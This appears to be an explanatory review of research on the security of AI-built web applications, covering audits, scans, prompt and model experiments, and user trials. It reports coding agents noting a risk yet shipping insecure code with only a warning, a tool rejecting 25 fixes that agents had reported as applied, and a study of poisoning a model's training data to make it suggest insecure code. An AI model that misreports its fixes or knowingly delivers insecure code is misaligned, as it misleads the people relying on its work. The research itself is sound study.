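Agents also leave steps to the user without saying so. The 72 flaws in the "step left to the user" row arose because the application depended on a routine task that a professional would do without prompting, such as changing a default password or updating a package. In one project, the application exported its database to backup files, and the agent's design relied on the owner to keep those files out of the public copy of the code. The owner published everything, including customers' names, email addresses and scrambled passwords. An experienced developer would have known to exclude the files, but a physiotherapist building her own site would have no reason to know this.

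### Scans from the outside

Escape, a company that sells security scanners, looked at many more applications but saw much less of each. According to its *Methodology*, Escape collected 5,600, mostly from Lovable's directory of launched projects, with smaller numbers from Base44, Create.xyz and other services. Its scanner read the code that each site sends to visitors' browsers and recorded any keys and the addresses of any data services. A second scanner then tested those services in a "passive" mode that avoided harmful requests. To confirm that a permission check was missing, Escape repeated a request without a login token and checked whether the data still came back. Its staff reviewed some of the findings by hand.

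Escape reports more than 2,000 vulnerabilities, over 400 exposed secrets and 175 cases of exposed personal data, including medical records and bank account numbers. Many of the problems concerned Supabase, which stores the data for a large number of Lovable sites. Each such site sends a public key to the browser by design, and the key is harmless as long as row-level rules limit what its holder can read. Escape found sites where those rules were missing or wrong, and others that had published a service key, which gives far wider access and belongs only on the server.

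That comes to about 0.36 vulnerabilities per application, against 5.9 in the audit by Deng and colleagues. The sixteenfold difference is plausible because Escape worked without the source code and mostly without logging in, so it would rarely notice that one logged-in customer could read another's booking. Escape calls its figures a lower bound. It has a commercial interest in alarming numbers, but its caution about scanning strangers' websites would tend to lower them. It still found medical records, even though for legal reasons it excluded sites it could recognise as educational or health-related. The physiotherapist's site would therefore probably not have been in the sample.

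Red Access, an Israeli security firm, searched for applications that anyone could open although they contained private material. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the firm found 380,000 publicly accessible assets built with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify, about 5,000 of which contained sensitive corporate data. The Hacker News' *What 2,000 Exposed Vibe-Coded Apps Reveal* (2026), which summarises the firm's own report, is more cautious. It reports that about 5,000 assets looked corporate and more than 2,000 of those held sensitive data, or roughly half of one per cent of all the assets found. That share does not show how often the other assets exposed private data, because Red Access concentrated on material that looked as if it belonged to a company.

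Axios opened several of the applications itself. One showed the complete customer service conversations of a British cabinet supplier, and another showed the internal finances of a Brazilian bank. Red Access says it also found conversations with patients at a long-term care facility for children, and a couple's plans for a holiday in Belgium.

The companies that host these applications objected. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that users choose whether an application is public and that public applications are supposed to be reachable. Base44 said that two of the applications were public by their owners' choice, and both Base44 and Lovable complained that Red Access had not given them the addresses they needed to investigate. Masad's objection is partly fair, because a public website is not a flaw. But some of the applications Axios had viewed were no longer public within days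 of the companies being notified, so at least some owners had presumably not meant to publish them. Red Access also says that some of the tools made applications public unless the user changed a setting.

Exploiting this takes no skill, and no test of the generated code would detect it, because the code may be faultless. Many of the applications were internal tools built by employees of larger organisations without telling anyone, so the findings only partly describe small operators. But a freelancer could make the same mistake with an administration page that lists every booking.

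### Files that programmers credited to AI

*Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (Fu, Liang et al., 2023) examined 733 snippets from ordinary GitHub projects that developers had produced with GitHub Copilot and two similar tools. Together, several scanners flagged a security weakness in 29.5% of the Python snippets and 24.2% of the JavaScript ones. The weaknesses included predictable random numbers, which matter in a password-reset code but not in choosing a background colour.

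In *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Schreiber and Tippe (2025) identified AI-generated files by searching for comments that credited a tool, such as "by ChatGPT" or "using GitHub Copilot". They gathered the files in February 2024, and more than 90% came from ChatGPT. Of the 7,117 files they could analyse, 12.1% had at least one weakness according to CodeQL, GitHub's code scanner. Whichever tool had written them, Python files had weaknesses more often (16% to 18%) than JavaScript files (about 9%).

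Both results are much lower than 91%, partly because they measure units smaller than an application. The median application in Deng and colleagues' collection has 100 files, so if 12% of files had a weakness, nearly every application would contain several. The rest of the gap comes from what a scanner can detect. CodeQL reports things that few customers would call a security problem, such as a program that fails to close a file, but it can't detect that a booking page lacks an ownership check. Schreiber and Tippe note that it misses logical flaws in general. Their figure can therefore be too high or too low, depending on how it is used.

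It is also uncertain who wrote the flawed lines. Schreiber and Tippe treated everything after the comment as AI-generated, but the first weakness typically came 43 lines later, and a human may have written that part. People who credit ChatGPT in a comment are also unusual, and the researchers suspect that many are students or beginners. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) uses a more dependable method, identifying AI-authored commits from explicit signals in the project's history, which ties the AI to a particular change. It found such commits in 6,699 projects. This method would still miss code that somebody pasted from a chat window and committed under their own name.

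### The missing human-written applications

Neither Deng and colleagues nor Escape audited human-written applications the same way. The 91% figure therefore can't show that AI made these sites worse, because nobody knows how many hand-built sites by similar people would have passed.

The paper by Deng and colleagues prints OWASP's rates next to its results. Broken access control affects 3.74% of applications in OWASP's data and 64% in the audit. Injection affects 3.08% and 54%, respectively. Deng and colleagues warn against concluding that AI makes access-control flaws seventeen times as common, because the two sets of data differ greatly in scope and in how people looked for flaws. Escape's scan shows how much the way people look for flaws can matter. Two studies of AI-built applications, both including many made with Lovable, arrived at averages that differ by a factor of sixteen, about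 as large as the gap with OWASP.

Deng and colleagues draw a weaker conclusion from the order of the categories. Injection ranks second in their audit and fifth in OWASP's data, while authentication failures rank third and eighth. They read this as a hint that vibe coding is especially poor at checking who users are and what they type. They may be right, but the order also depends on the method. An auditor with the source code can read a comment saying that the password check will come later, whereas a scanner that sees only a working login page would need to try a wrong password to find that the check is missing.

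## Experiments that change the prompt, the model or the tool

A freelancer can reword a request, pay for a better model, add instructions to the agent's harness or build on another platform. Researchers have tested these choices by asking for the same software several times and changing one thing between attempts. Some changes that cost almost nothing prevented more than half of the flaws under test, but one that sounds careful made those flaws much more common.

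### Replaying 70 old flaws

Deng and colleagues tried to reproduce 70 of the flaws they had confirmed in live applications. For each one, they restored the project to its state just before the flaw appeared, asked an agent for the same feature, and checked by hand whether the same or a similar flaw came back. The 70 flaws cover seven of the eight failure modes. The researchers left out the eighth, invented technical details, because it is hard to reproduce.

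The baseline used an agent's default harness, a short request of the kind a non-expert would type, and GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle of three models in that family. Seven other set-ups each changed one thing. With three repeats of everything, this came to 1,680 runs, or 210 per set-up. (Some later papers cite an earlier version with 360 runs.)

| Set-up | Runs in which the flaw returned | Share |
|---|---|---|
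| Request adds "ready for production" | 23 | 11.0% |
| Harness with security instructions | 25 | 11.9% |
| Request asks for well-structured code | 48 | 22.9% |
| Request asks the agent to review its changes | 50 | 23.8% |
| Baseline | 54 | 25.7% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 55 | 26.2% |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 83 | 39.5% |
| Request gives detailed technical instructions | 96 | 45.7% |

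Non-experts can use both of the best set-ups. One adds three words to the request. The other gives the agent security instructions from a published "skill", a set of written guidance that takes no knowledge of security to install. Their results differ by only two runs, so they are effectively tied. The requests for tidy code and for a self-check beat the baseline by six and four runs, respectively. Those gains could easily be luck, because in 22% of the combinations of flaw and set-up, three identical attempts did not all have the same result. A freelancer who gets a secure login page once therefore can't assume that the same request will produce another.

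The phrase "ready for production" worked best on flaws caused by unstated security rules, the most common problem in live applications. These flaws returned in 24.2% of baseline runs and 6.1% of runs with the phrase. Deng and colleagues think the phrase helps by making robustness part of what counts as finished. It helped less with bug fixes that loosen security, which still brought the flaw back in about a quarter of runs. Flaws from temporary code that the agent never finished returned in six of 21 runs, both with and without the security instructions.

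The researchers checked only for the old flaw, so an agent that avoided it but introduced a different one would have counted as safe. They also changed one thing at a time, and nobody knows whether the phrase and the security instructions together would work better than either alone. If the phrase reduced every kind of flaw in the same proportion, an application the size of the booking site would have about two flaws instead of about four.

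### Why detailed instructions backfired

The detailed request described the same feature in technical terms but did not mention the security requirement, and it nearly doubled the rate at which flaws returned. After reading the agents' records, Deng and colleagues concluded that the agents had followed the instructions more literally and used their own judgement less.

Suppose a freelancer asks for a server route that returns all bookings and a page that shows each customer only her own. An agent that does exactly this sends every customer's bookings to every browser. A vaguer request for a "My bookings" page would have let the agent filter the bookings on the server. Similarly, Sun and colleagues found that telling agents to follow a project's existing code style made them copy more of the project's flaws.

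This is awkward for people with some technical knowledge, since they are the ones likely to specify a design. The risk comes from specifying a design without knowing its security consequences, not from detail itself. Lists of security requirements are also detailed, and they helped in the experiments described below.

### Paying for a stronger model

Moving from Luna to Terra cut the rate from 39.5% to 25.7%, but Sol did no better than Terra. On unstated rules, Sol and Terra tied at 16 of 66 runs. Sol did somewhat better where the pressure to get something working had caused the original flaw, and somewhat worse elsewhere, but each difference was six runs or fewer.

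Three models from one family are a narrow basis for a general rule. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) compared thirteen current models and found that security rises with capability, but the most capable agents still wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten SusVibes tasks. A freelancer using the cheapest model would probably benefit from upgrading. For a freelancer already using a mid-priced model, the evidence favours changing the request first, because that is free and had a much larger effect in the replay.

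### Noticing a risk without fixing it

In 90 of the 434 runs where the old flaw came back (20.7%), the agent noted the risk while working but still delivered the insecure code, often with a warning, comment or recommendation instead of a fix. The comment found beside the skipped password comparison in a live application is an example of the same behaviour.

The 20.7% counts only risks that the agent wrote down unprompted, and Sun and colleagues found that agents can usually spot their own flaws when asked. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on secure code generation, describes a "knowledge–actuation gap" in which models usually know the relevant security concepts but lose much of that knowledge when they have to write working code. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026) suggests one reason. Agents exploring an existing project mostly searched for code related to the feature and came across the relevant safeguard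 in only 27% to 36% of runs.

If agents can spot their own flaws, asking them to check ought to help. In the replay it barely did, and the wording may be why. The request told the agent to review its changes without giving it a standard to review them against. Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code*, gave agents a standard. They had five coding assistants build the same small website with a login, using four prompts:

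- The first listed the pages and asked for code that was "production-ready".
- The second was the same but also asked for a secure system.
- The third added a long list of login requirements drawn from guidelines by NIST, the US standards agency, such as limits on failed login attempts.
- The fourth gave the model the list again with its earlier code, told it to mark each requirement as complete, partial or missing, and had it fill the gaps.

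Singh and colleagues read the code and attacked running copies of it. With the first two prompts, the assistants consistently left out important protections, particularly against password guessing. The list clearly improved the code, and the second pass against the list produced the best results.

This result is compatible with the success of "ready for production" in the replay, because the two studies measured different things. Deng and colleagues asked whether one particular flaw came back, while Singh and colleagues counted missing protections against a demanding standard. The phrase can halve how often that flaw returns and still leave many protections missing. All three prompts for a new website in Singh's test included the phrase, so the test can't show what it added. The test also covered only one small website, built without the database tools that normally guard against injection.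 A freelancer could paste a list of protections into the prompt and ask for a second pass, provided he knows that the list exists, but a list about logins wouldn't cover who may read a booking.

In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), agents wrote tests for their own code, ran them and repaired whatever failed. This made 71 answers both working and secure, while 11 that had been both got worse. The average gain across four openly available models was 2.6%. Only ten of the security improvements came without a gain in function, so the method mostly repaired code that hadn't worked.

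A harness can go further and refuse to accept unfinished work. Deng and colleagues recommend that an unresolved risk should block the agent from completing a task. *ProdPilot* (Khalid, Asif and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar tool for two common kinds of JavaScript project. The tool checks 50 requirements for going live, such as keeping passwords out of the code, and accepts a fix only if the check that found the problem now passes. On 23 sample projects, it rejected 25 of 237 fixes that had been reported as applied. This suits non-experts because the decision no longer depends on their judgement, but such a tool can block only the problems it checks for.

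### One paragraph of security requirements

*The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026) also tested security requirements on whole applications built from scratch. Andročec wrote 100 specifications, from a page that greets visitors by name to systems with several kinds of user. Claude Code and Codex each built every application twice, once from the plain specification and once with a paragraph of security requirements added. That paragraph, identical every time, asked for OWASP good practice and named specific measures, such as strong password hashing, safe database queries, secure cookies and access limits that keep users to their own records.

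Andročec ran the same scanners over all 400 applications. Those built from the plain specification averaged about 20 findings each, while those built with the added paragraph averaged between 13 and 14. After adjusting for the tool, the language and the complexity of the application, the reduction was 35%, with a plausible range of 29% to 40%. The reduction was similar for both agents, so an operator could probably reuse the paragraph with another tool. It was around 40% for the simpler specifications and 26% to 30% for the more complex ones, although the evidence for that difference is weak.

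These are scanner findings, and nobody confirmed that an attacker could exploit any of them. *A.S.E 2.0* compared a scanner with a real attack on 28,984 pieces of working code, and the two disagreed 36.8% of the time. The scanner missed 40% of the code that the attack broke and flagged 27% of the code that resisted it. Andročec used different scanners, so these rates don't apply directly to those findings. Similarly, in Kadam's re-test, published security techniques reduced scanner hits far more often than they raised the share of code that was both working and secure.

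Most of the reduction came from settings that are the same for any website, such as the protective instructions a site sends to browsers. These settings are worth having, but scanners rarely detect a missing ownership check, so the experiment does not show whether the paragraph reduced broken access control.

### The packages that came with it

The paragraph also changed what the agents installed. The average number of direct third-party dependencies per application rose from about three to more than six, and some of these packages served no purpose. Among the JavaScript applications, 20 specifications described software with no users or accounts, yet 36 of the 38 comparable builds with the paragraph included a login or session package, against 17 of the 38 without it. The agents had apparently read a requirement such as "secure session cookies" as a feature to build.

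More packages meant more published warnings about known vulnerabilities in them, which programmers call advisories. Serious findings went in opposite directions:

| High-severity findings | Plain specification | With security paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| In the application's own code | 103 | 54 |
| Advisories about packages | 198 | 344 |
| Total | 301 | 398 |

The agents' code had about half as many serious findings, but the total including packages went up by a third. This was because there were more packages, as the number of serious advisories per package hardly changed. The advisories that appeared only with the security paragraph all traced back to three packages, one for hashing passwords and two for storing data. Each of these pulls in a chain of older tools to compile part of itself during installation. Much of that chain probably never runs on the finished site, where a visitor could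 reach it, so total risk likely rose less than the table suggests.

The number of serious advisories varied greatly with the choice of package. Twelve applications used only equivalents that need no compiling, and they had none. All 67 that used at least one package that needs compiling had serious advisories, five on average. Andročec noticed this pattern only after seeing the data, and the agents chose the packages themselves, so it is still a hypothesis, though a promising one. Naming the safer packages in the prompt would be easy to test and copy, but the names will go out of date, and a non-expert won't know when.

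An automatic check at installation requires less of the operator. In Datadog's *Putting models to the secure coding test* (2026), agents had to install packages through a free tool that blocks those with known problems. The tool stopped four of the six builds from installing an outdated file-upload package with eight serious vulnerabilities. The agents then switched to a clean version without help.

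### Rules that only the operator knows

Datadog, which sells monitoring and security software, mainly tested "plan mode", in which an agent proposes a design for approval before writing any code. Three models each built a small document portal, once with a plan and once without. Planning made no consistent difference. One model did better on some points, and another produced the worst flaw of the test, a default signing key written into the code. If the owner forgot to replace the key, a stranger could pose as an administrator.

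All six portals let any logged-in user open anyone else's documents. The request did not say that documents were private, and the question did not come up in any of the planning sessions. Datadog counts this as a critical flaw in every build. That is a little harsh, because a portal with search and comments might be meant for sharing. A human developer could have read the request the same way, but would probably have asked whether documents should be private.

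The non-expert has an advantage here. The physiotherapist may not know what a session cookie is, but she knows that customers should see only their own bookings and that the receptionist needs to see the times but not the notes. She can state both rules in plain English. Datadog did not test whether stating them would have closed the gap, and she would still need to check both rules from a second customer's account.

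### Training a model to look for hidden risks

Small operators can't make some fixes themselves, such as retraining a model. *SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.6 Sol with a much smaller open model, Qwen 3.5 35B, on the same features. The smaller model was less than half as likely to plan and test effectively for security needs that the request left unstated. The researchers then trained the smaller model on 1,648 examples of four kinds: ordinary coding, coding with a hint about the danger, working out a request's unstated security requirements, and writing security tests.

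They continued the training in two ways. One gave the model a full reward for code that worked and was secure, and half for code that worked but was insecure. The other trained the model to imitate the answers it gave when it had a hint about the flaw, so that it would give similar answers without the hint.

On BaxBench, the share of tasks with working and secure code rose by up to 6.9 percentage points. A harder test used 78 SusVibes tasks involving types of flaw that the training didn't cover. The hint-trained version produced working code on 38.5% of these tasks, up from 20.5%, and code that was both working and secure on 19.2%, up from 7.7%. The share of working solutions that contained the flaw fell from about 63% to 50%. Neither version was best on both tests.

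Examples of secure code were not enough by themselves. A model trained only on those got worse at writing secure features in existing projects, and its score on one test fell from 13.3% to 9.3%. The training ran on eight high-end graphics processors, so small operators will benefit only if model makers adopt a similar method.

### Safer defaults on building platforms

Secure platform defaults are the most accessible measure because they protect even people who have never heard of the problem, but they are also the least well tested. OX Security's *Are AI App Builders Secure?* reports that Lovable, Base44 and Bolt all failed a basic security test and that their built-in checks were unreliable, but OX sells security products and tried only a simple application. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* reports that Bolt leaves row-level security off by default.

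da Mota (2026), in *Comparing the Quality of Code Generated by Vibe Coding Tools*, gave Lovable, v0 and Replit the same request three times each and scanned the nine resulting applications. The scanner reported 1,107 issues, all classed as bugs or code-quality problems and none as vulnerabilities. People have confirmed many security flaws in similar live applications, so this result reflects the scanner's limits more than the platforms' security.

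Supabase, the database service behind many Lovable sites, has made the clearest change to a default. Until this year, visitors' browsers could query any new table in a standard Supabase project as soon as it was created, unless row-level rules blocked them. Under the new default, browsers cannot query a new table until somebody explicitly grants access (Supabase, 2026). This applies to new projects from the end of May and to existing ones from 30 October. Supabase explains that the old default relied on a person reviewing each change, whereas agents now create many tables that nobody reviews. Older tables keep the access they had, so the change does not fix sites that are already exposed.

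It also doesn't write the row-level rules. When a page fails because access is missing, the database returns an error that includes the command to grant it, so an agent can fix the problem itself. An agent that runs the command and skips the rules will make the page work but may open the whole table to anyone on the internet. In the replay by Deng and colleagues, bug fixes that weakened security were the type of flaw most likely to recur, appearing in 48.1% of baseline runs.

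## Experiments with people doing security tasks

In most of the laboratory tests described so far, researchers scored the code as the model or agent left it. A freelancer might rewrite that code, look up a safer method, or accept it without reading it, and that choice affects how secure the site is. To measure this, researchers give people the same kinds of task with and without AI. They have run only a few such trials, mostly with small groups and older tools.

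### The first trials

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues recruited 47 people, two-thirds of them undergraduates. They gave 33 of them an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, and the other 14 worked without one. Everyone could search the web. In two hours, participants tried six short problems. The researchers scored five of them: encrypting text, signing a message, opening files only from a permitted folder, adding a row to a database, and turning a number into text in the language C.

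The group with AI did worse on four of the five tasks. For example, 21% of them wrote secure encryption code, compared with 43% of the group without AI, and 12% wrote a secure file-opening function, compared with 29%. In the database task, 36% of the AI group wrote code vulnerable to SQL injection. The paper's text gives 7% for the group without AI, but its table of results implies 21%.

This trial does not prove that AI makes code less secure, though people often cite it as proof. In a group of 14, one person's answer changes the result by seven percentage points. When the researchers pooled the five tasks and adjusted for people's backgrounds, the odds of a secure answer were about half as high with AI, but the plausible range ran from roughly a quarter as high to no difference. If AI had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about 6% of such trials (p = 0.056),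 just over the 5% that researchers usually allow. After correcting for testing five tasks, the researchers found no statistically significant effect on any single task in this analysis.

Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, asked 58 students to write a shopping-list program in C, where small memory mistakes can let an attacker take over a program. Half had an assistant, built on another Codex model, that completed code as they typed. The researchers tested whether severe bugs per line were at most 10% more common with AI. The results supported this for code that compiled, but were not quite strong enough to support it for code that also passed basic tests.

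The researchers counted bugs per line, and a count per person would have made AI look worse. Students with the assistant finished 124 functions that passed the basic tests, and the others finished 84. The functions averaged about the same number of severe bugs (2.24 with AI and 2.14 without), so the AI group's working code had 278 severe bugs in total, about half again as many as the other group's 180. Similarly, the freelancer who builds four sites instead of one produces more bugs in total even if the number per site hardly changes.

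In *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (Asare, Asokan and Nagappan, 2023), 25 people, mostly graduate students, each wrote one C program with GitHub Copilot and another without it. On the easier task, a sign-in function, the median security score was 82 out of 100 either way. On the harder one, which processed a file of transactions, the median was 54 with Copilot and 42 without. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36), though the paper presents it as a possible benefit on harder problems. Of the 17 people with working answers to both tasks, eight scored higher with Copilot and nine without.

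*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh et al., 2023) studied a different risk, in which an attacker "poisons" a model by planting insecure examples in its training data, so that certain requests bring up insecure code. The researchers assigned 30 professional developers, including 12 security experts, to a poisoned chat-style tool, a poisoned line-completion tool, or no tool. Depending on the task, 70% to 100% of the code written with the chat-style tool was vulnerable, compared with 30% to 80% for the line-completion tool. Professionals usually failed to catch bad code when a tool gave them a whole block of it. The figures don't measure how often an ordinary assistant writes insecure code, because the researchers made the suggestions bad on purpose.

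### Why the early results differ

The three trials of ordinary assistants differed in almost everything except the family of models behind them:

| Trial | People | Languages | Time allowed | Security measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues | 47 | Python, JavaScript, C | 2 hours for all tasks | Share of secure answers |
| Sandoval and colleagues | 58 | C | 2 weeks | Severe bugs per line |
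| Asare and colleagues | 25 | C | 1 hour per task | Share of possible flaws avoided |

Differences in programming language, and in the kinds of flaw that come with each, probably explain most of the disagreement. The other two trials used only C and found little or no effect, and Perry and colleagues had no clear result on their C task either. Their AI group did worse on the Python and JavaScript tasks, where the programmer mainly has to choose the right library or pattern. Codex often suggested the wrong one. For the signing task it suggested libraries whose own documentation warns that they are insecure, and for the database task it put the user's text directly into the command.

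In C, the students made much the same mistakes as the model. Sandoval and colleagues traced each bug in the AI group's code to its origin and found that people had written 60% of the lines and introduced 63% of the bugs. An assistant that introduces bugs at about the same rate as its user won't much change how many bugs the code has.

Chance may account for some of the rest, since all three trials were small. The Python and JavaScript tasks are the relevant ones for someone building a booking site, but newer models handle the choices in those tasks much better.

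### Freelancers building a small website

The largest trial is also the closest to the booking site. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) analysed 159 developers recruited through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, who had an average of six and a half years' experience. Each built a small Python website where people could register, log in, and add and delete links. A third worked without AI, a third used the free version of Google's Gemini, and a third used the paid version. The researchers told everyone to pay attention to security.

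Two reviewers checked each working site for five kinds of flaw and gave one point for each kind the developer avoided. One of the five was cross-site request forgery, in which another website makes a logged-in visitor's browser send a request the visitor didn't intend, such as cancelling a booking.

| Share of working sites with the flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
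| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Poor input checking | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Average score out of 5 | 1.81 | 2.07 | 2.26 |

The sites built with AI scored slightly higher, but the differences were not statistically significant. The gap between paid Gemini and no AI came closest (p = 0.065). Almost all of the improvement came from password storage and SQL injection. Both flaws have a standard fix, like those that agents avoided in the tests by Tenzai and DryRun. In all three groups, the average site still had about three of the five flaws.

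SQL injection rates suggest how much the tools have changed. Without AI, 21% of participants in the trial by Perry and colleagues wrote code with this flaw, according to the paper's table, the same as in the trial by Jost and colleagues. Among participants using AI, the rate was 36% in the earlier trial, which used Codex, and about 10% in the later one, which used Gemini. The tasks and participants were different, so the match between the two groups without AI may be a coincidence. It is plausible, though, that AI went from raising the rate to lowering it, because current models usually avoid SQL injection in other tests too.

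The score leaves out broken access control, the most common problem that Deng and colleagues found in live applications. Nobody reported whether one user of these sites could delete another user's links. Checking this might have shown a larger effect of AI, in either direction.

More experienced programmers wrote somewhat more secure code, whichever tool they had. Security experience made no such difference, as people with some security training or practice averaged 1.95 and people with none averaged 2.20. People with no security experience who used paid Gemini had the highest average of any subgroup, 2.68, compared with 1.80 for similar people without AI. Each of those subgroups had about 20 people, so the gap may be due to chance. If it holds up in a larger trial, it would be good news for small operators, most of whom have no security experience. One participant with little security knowledge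 reported trusting Gemini's code because they didn't know enough to tell whether it was insecure.

### Forty-four developers, with and without Copilot

Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, used harder tasks. They hired 44 professional developers through the Freelancer marketplace. Each did one Java task with GitHub Copilot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o at the time, and a different one without it. The researchers varied the order, recorded the screens, and told participants that their code would be judged for security as well as function.

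The first task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. The second was to let a desktop program read the number of unread messages in someone's Gmail account through OAuth, which lets a program use an account on another service without seeing its password. A booking site that writes appointments into the physiotherapist's Google Calendar would also need OAuth.

Copilot clearly helped people get things working. Everybody finished the first task, in 14 minutes on average with Copilot and 26 without. In the second, 20 of 22 people produced working code with Copilot, compared with 10 of 22 without it, and the average time fell from 62 minutes to 23.

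Nobody in either group wrote fully secure code. A safe connection needs a current version of the encryption standard, a check that the server's certificate (its digital proof of identity) is genuine, and a check that the certificate belongs to the server the program meant to reach. Nineteen of 22 people without Copilot and 18 of 22 with it chose an outdated version or left the version open. Two people without Copilot and one with it accepted any certificate. Nobody checked the server's name, so an attacker with a genuine certificate for another site could have intercepted the traffic.

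The results of the Gmail task were similar. People with and without Copilot kept the program's secret in the code or in an unencrypted file, and nobody added the standard protections against forged requests or stolen login codes. Two people without Copilot sent data over an unencrypted connection, but nobody with Copilot did. Mousavi and colleagues found no significant effect of Copilot on any kind of mistake.

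That doesn't quite mean that Copilot is neutral. One missing protection was enough to fail, and a test that everybody fails can't separate better code from worse. Copilot also doubled the number of people who got the Gmail task working, which doubled the number of insecure programs that worked well enough to put into use.

### What people asked for

Only seven of the 44 developers mentioned security to Copilot, and five of those had just copied a sentence from the task. The other two cases show that asking can help but still fall short. One developer got the Gmail task working and asked for a security review. Copilot gave some sound advice about storing credentials, but the developer didn't apply it. The other told Copilot that it was a security expert. Copilot's first answer contained all three connection mistakes, along with a note that the certificate check needed replacing before real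 use. When asked to double-check the security, Copilot repaired the certificate check.

Mousavi and colleagues then added one more request to 38 saved conversations, asking for a review and improvements based on security best practices. On the connection task, Copilot fixed the version problem in 13 of 14 cases and the missing name check in 42%. On the Gmail task, it gave general advice about secrets but missed all the other standard protections. In the replay by Deng and colleagues, a general request to review changes barely helped, so mentioning security explicitly may matter. But Copilot was much better at finding simple mistakes than obscure ones, and a small operator is unlikely to know which kind remains.

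For *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), Bappy, Hossain and colleagues interviewed 15 professional engineers, then watched 14 of them do a short coding task with Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent. The engineers were in three cohorts: six who started work before AI tools were common, four who started as the tools spread, and five who have always had them. There was no group without AI, so the study can't show whether the agent made their code better or worse.

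In the interviews, many engineers raised security concerns about AI-generated code, and some named particular kinds of flaw. A few minutes later, according to the paper's main account, none of the 14 put a security requirement in their first request to the agent (one passage gives 12 of 14). Bappy and colleagues conclude that AI shifts attention to security from writing code to reviewing it. A programmer has to think about passwords at some point when writing a login function, but can skim past them when reading a finished one, especially under time pressure.

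This fits what the engineers said about themselves. One said, "I become lazy with AI tools", and described no longer reading line by line. Others thought their awareness had not suffered. They all described their habits from memory, and nobody measured how carefully they worked before they had AI.

Two of the 14 noticed a security problem that the task had not pointed out. One saw another missing ownership check: the agent's function for updating a profile took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the agent, after it had finished, whether any security concerns remained, and it identified a risk he had not thought of. One of the two had started work before AI tools were common, and the other as they spread. The cohorts did not differ reliably, although with so few people only a very large difference could have been detected. People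 were also sorted into cohorts imprecisely, since two in the oldest cohort reported only two years' experience, which doesn't fit a cut-off of 2022.

### Fixing flaws with AI

All of these tasks involved writing code, but small operators also have to repair it, for example after a customer or a scanner reports a problem. Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful or Harmful?*, have designed a trial of this with 60 Upwork freelancers, but so far have results only from a pilot with eight doctoral students. Each student had 20 minutes per program to fix four flawed Python programs, two by hand and two with GPT-4o mini. The researchers then tested the repaired programs with attacks the students had not seen.

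The students fully fixed 8 of 16 programs with AI and 7 of 16 without it, and were slightly faster with it (13.8 minutes on average against 15.6). Two repairs made without AI passed the visible tests but left the flaw in place, while none made with AI did. The researchers had expected more of these false repairs with AI. Sixteen attempts per condition are too few to show whether they were wrong, but several students reported understanding little about the flaws and relying on the assistant's answer with hardly any checking.

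Other researchers have tested whether people notice insecure suggestions. Serafini and colleagues gave 76 people a version of ChatGPT altered to recommend MD5, an outdated method of scrambling passwords, and many accepted the advice. In later papers, Biolo and colleagues write that neither warnings nor changes to the prompt overcame people's reliance on the tool, while Bappy and colleagues write that security prompts reduced the use of insecure code. Both groups write that developers trusted the advice too readily.

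### How confident people were

Perry and colleagues' most often repeated finding is that, on every task, the AI group rated its answers as more secure on average than the other group did, although its answers were usually less secure. Among people whose encryption code was insecure, those with AI rated its security at 3.5 out of 5 on average, and those without AI rated it at 2.0. The 2.0 may be the average of only two people, because the paper's results table lists only two people without AI whose code was classed as insecure.

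In the same trial's AI group, people who wrote insecure code on the file task rated their trust in the assistant 4.0 out of 5, while those who wrote secure code rated it 1.5. The secure group was only about four people, but the difference is what one would expect if the people who doubted the assistant were the ones who checked its work. Across the trial, 87% of the secure answers also differed substantially from anything the assistant had written.

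The larger trial by Mousavi and colleagues gives a different picture. After each task, participants said whether they agreed that they had solved it securely. Since none of the code was fully secure, anyone who agreed was wrong by the researchers' standard. These are the numbers out of 22 in each group, worked out from the paper's percentages:

| Task and condition | Believed it was secure | Neutral | Believed it was insecure |
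|---|---|---|---|
| Connection, no Copilot | 17 | 2 | 3 |
| Connection, Copilot | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| Gmail, no Copilot | 14 | 3 | 5 |
| Gmail, Copilot | 17 | 3 | 2 |

Across both tasks, 31 of 44 people believed their code was secure without Copilot, and the same number did with it. Copilot did not raise the number who were wrongly confident. Three people openly doubted their code when they had used Copilot, compared with eight when they had not, but the researchers found no statistically significant effect.

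False confidence is therefore common without AI, and there is little evidence that AI makes it worse. Asare and colleagues found that people without Copilot were less confident about the harder task, but their code also scored lower, so some of that doubt was justified. In the trial by Jost and colleagues, people's confidence in their own ability to write secure software differed little between the groups and did not predict how secure their sites were. A freelancer's confidence that a site is safe is a poor guide to its security, with or without AI.

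### From assistants to agents

None of the trials with a comparison group used a coding agent. Codex completed code or answered one request at a time, and the version of Copilot that Mousavi and colleagues tested ran on GPT-4o, which newer models surpassed long ago. The trials' rates of particular mistakes are therefore out of date.

Findings about people are likely to last longer than findings about models. Participants rarely asked for security, whether they used Copilot or a coding agent. Most also missed flaws in the finished code, even professionals who knew that someone would check it. A newer model would not obviously change these habits, although a better one makes them less harmful by leaving fewer flaws to miss.

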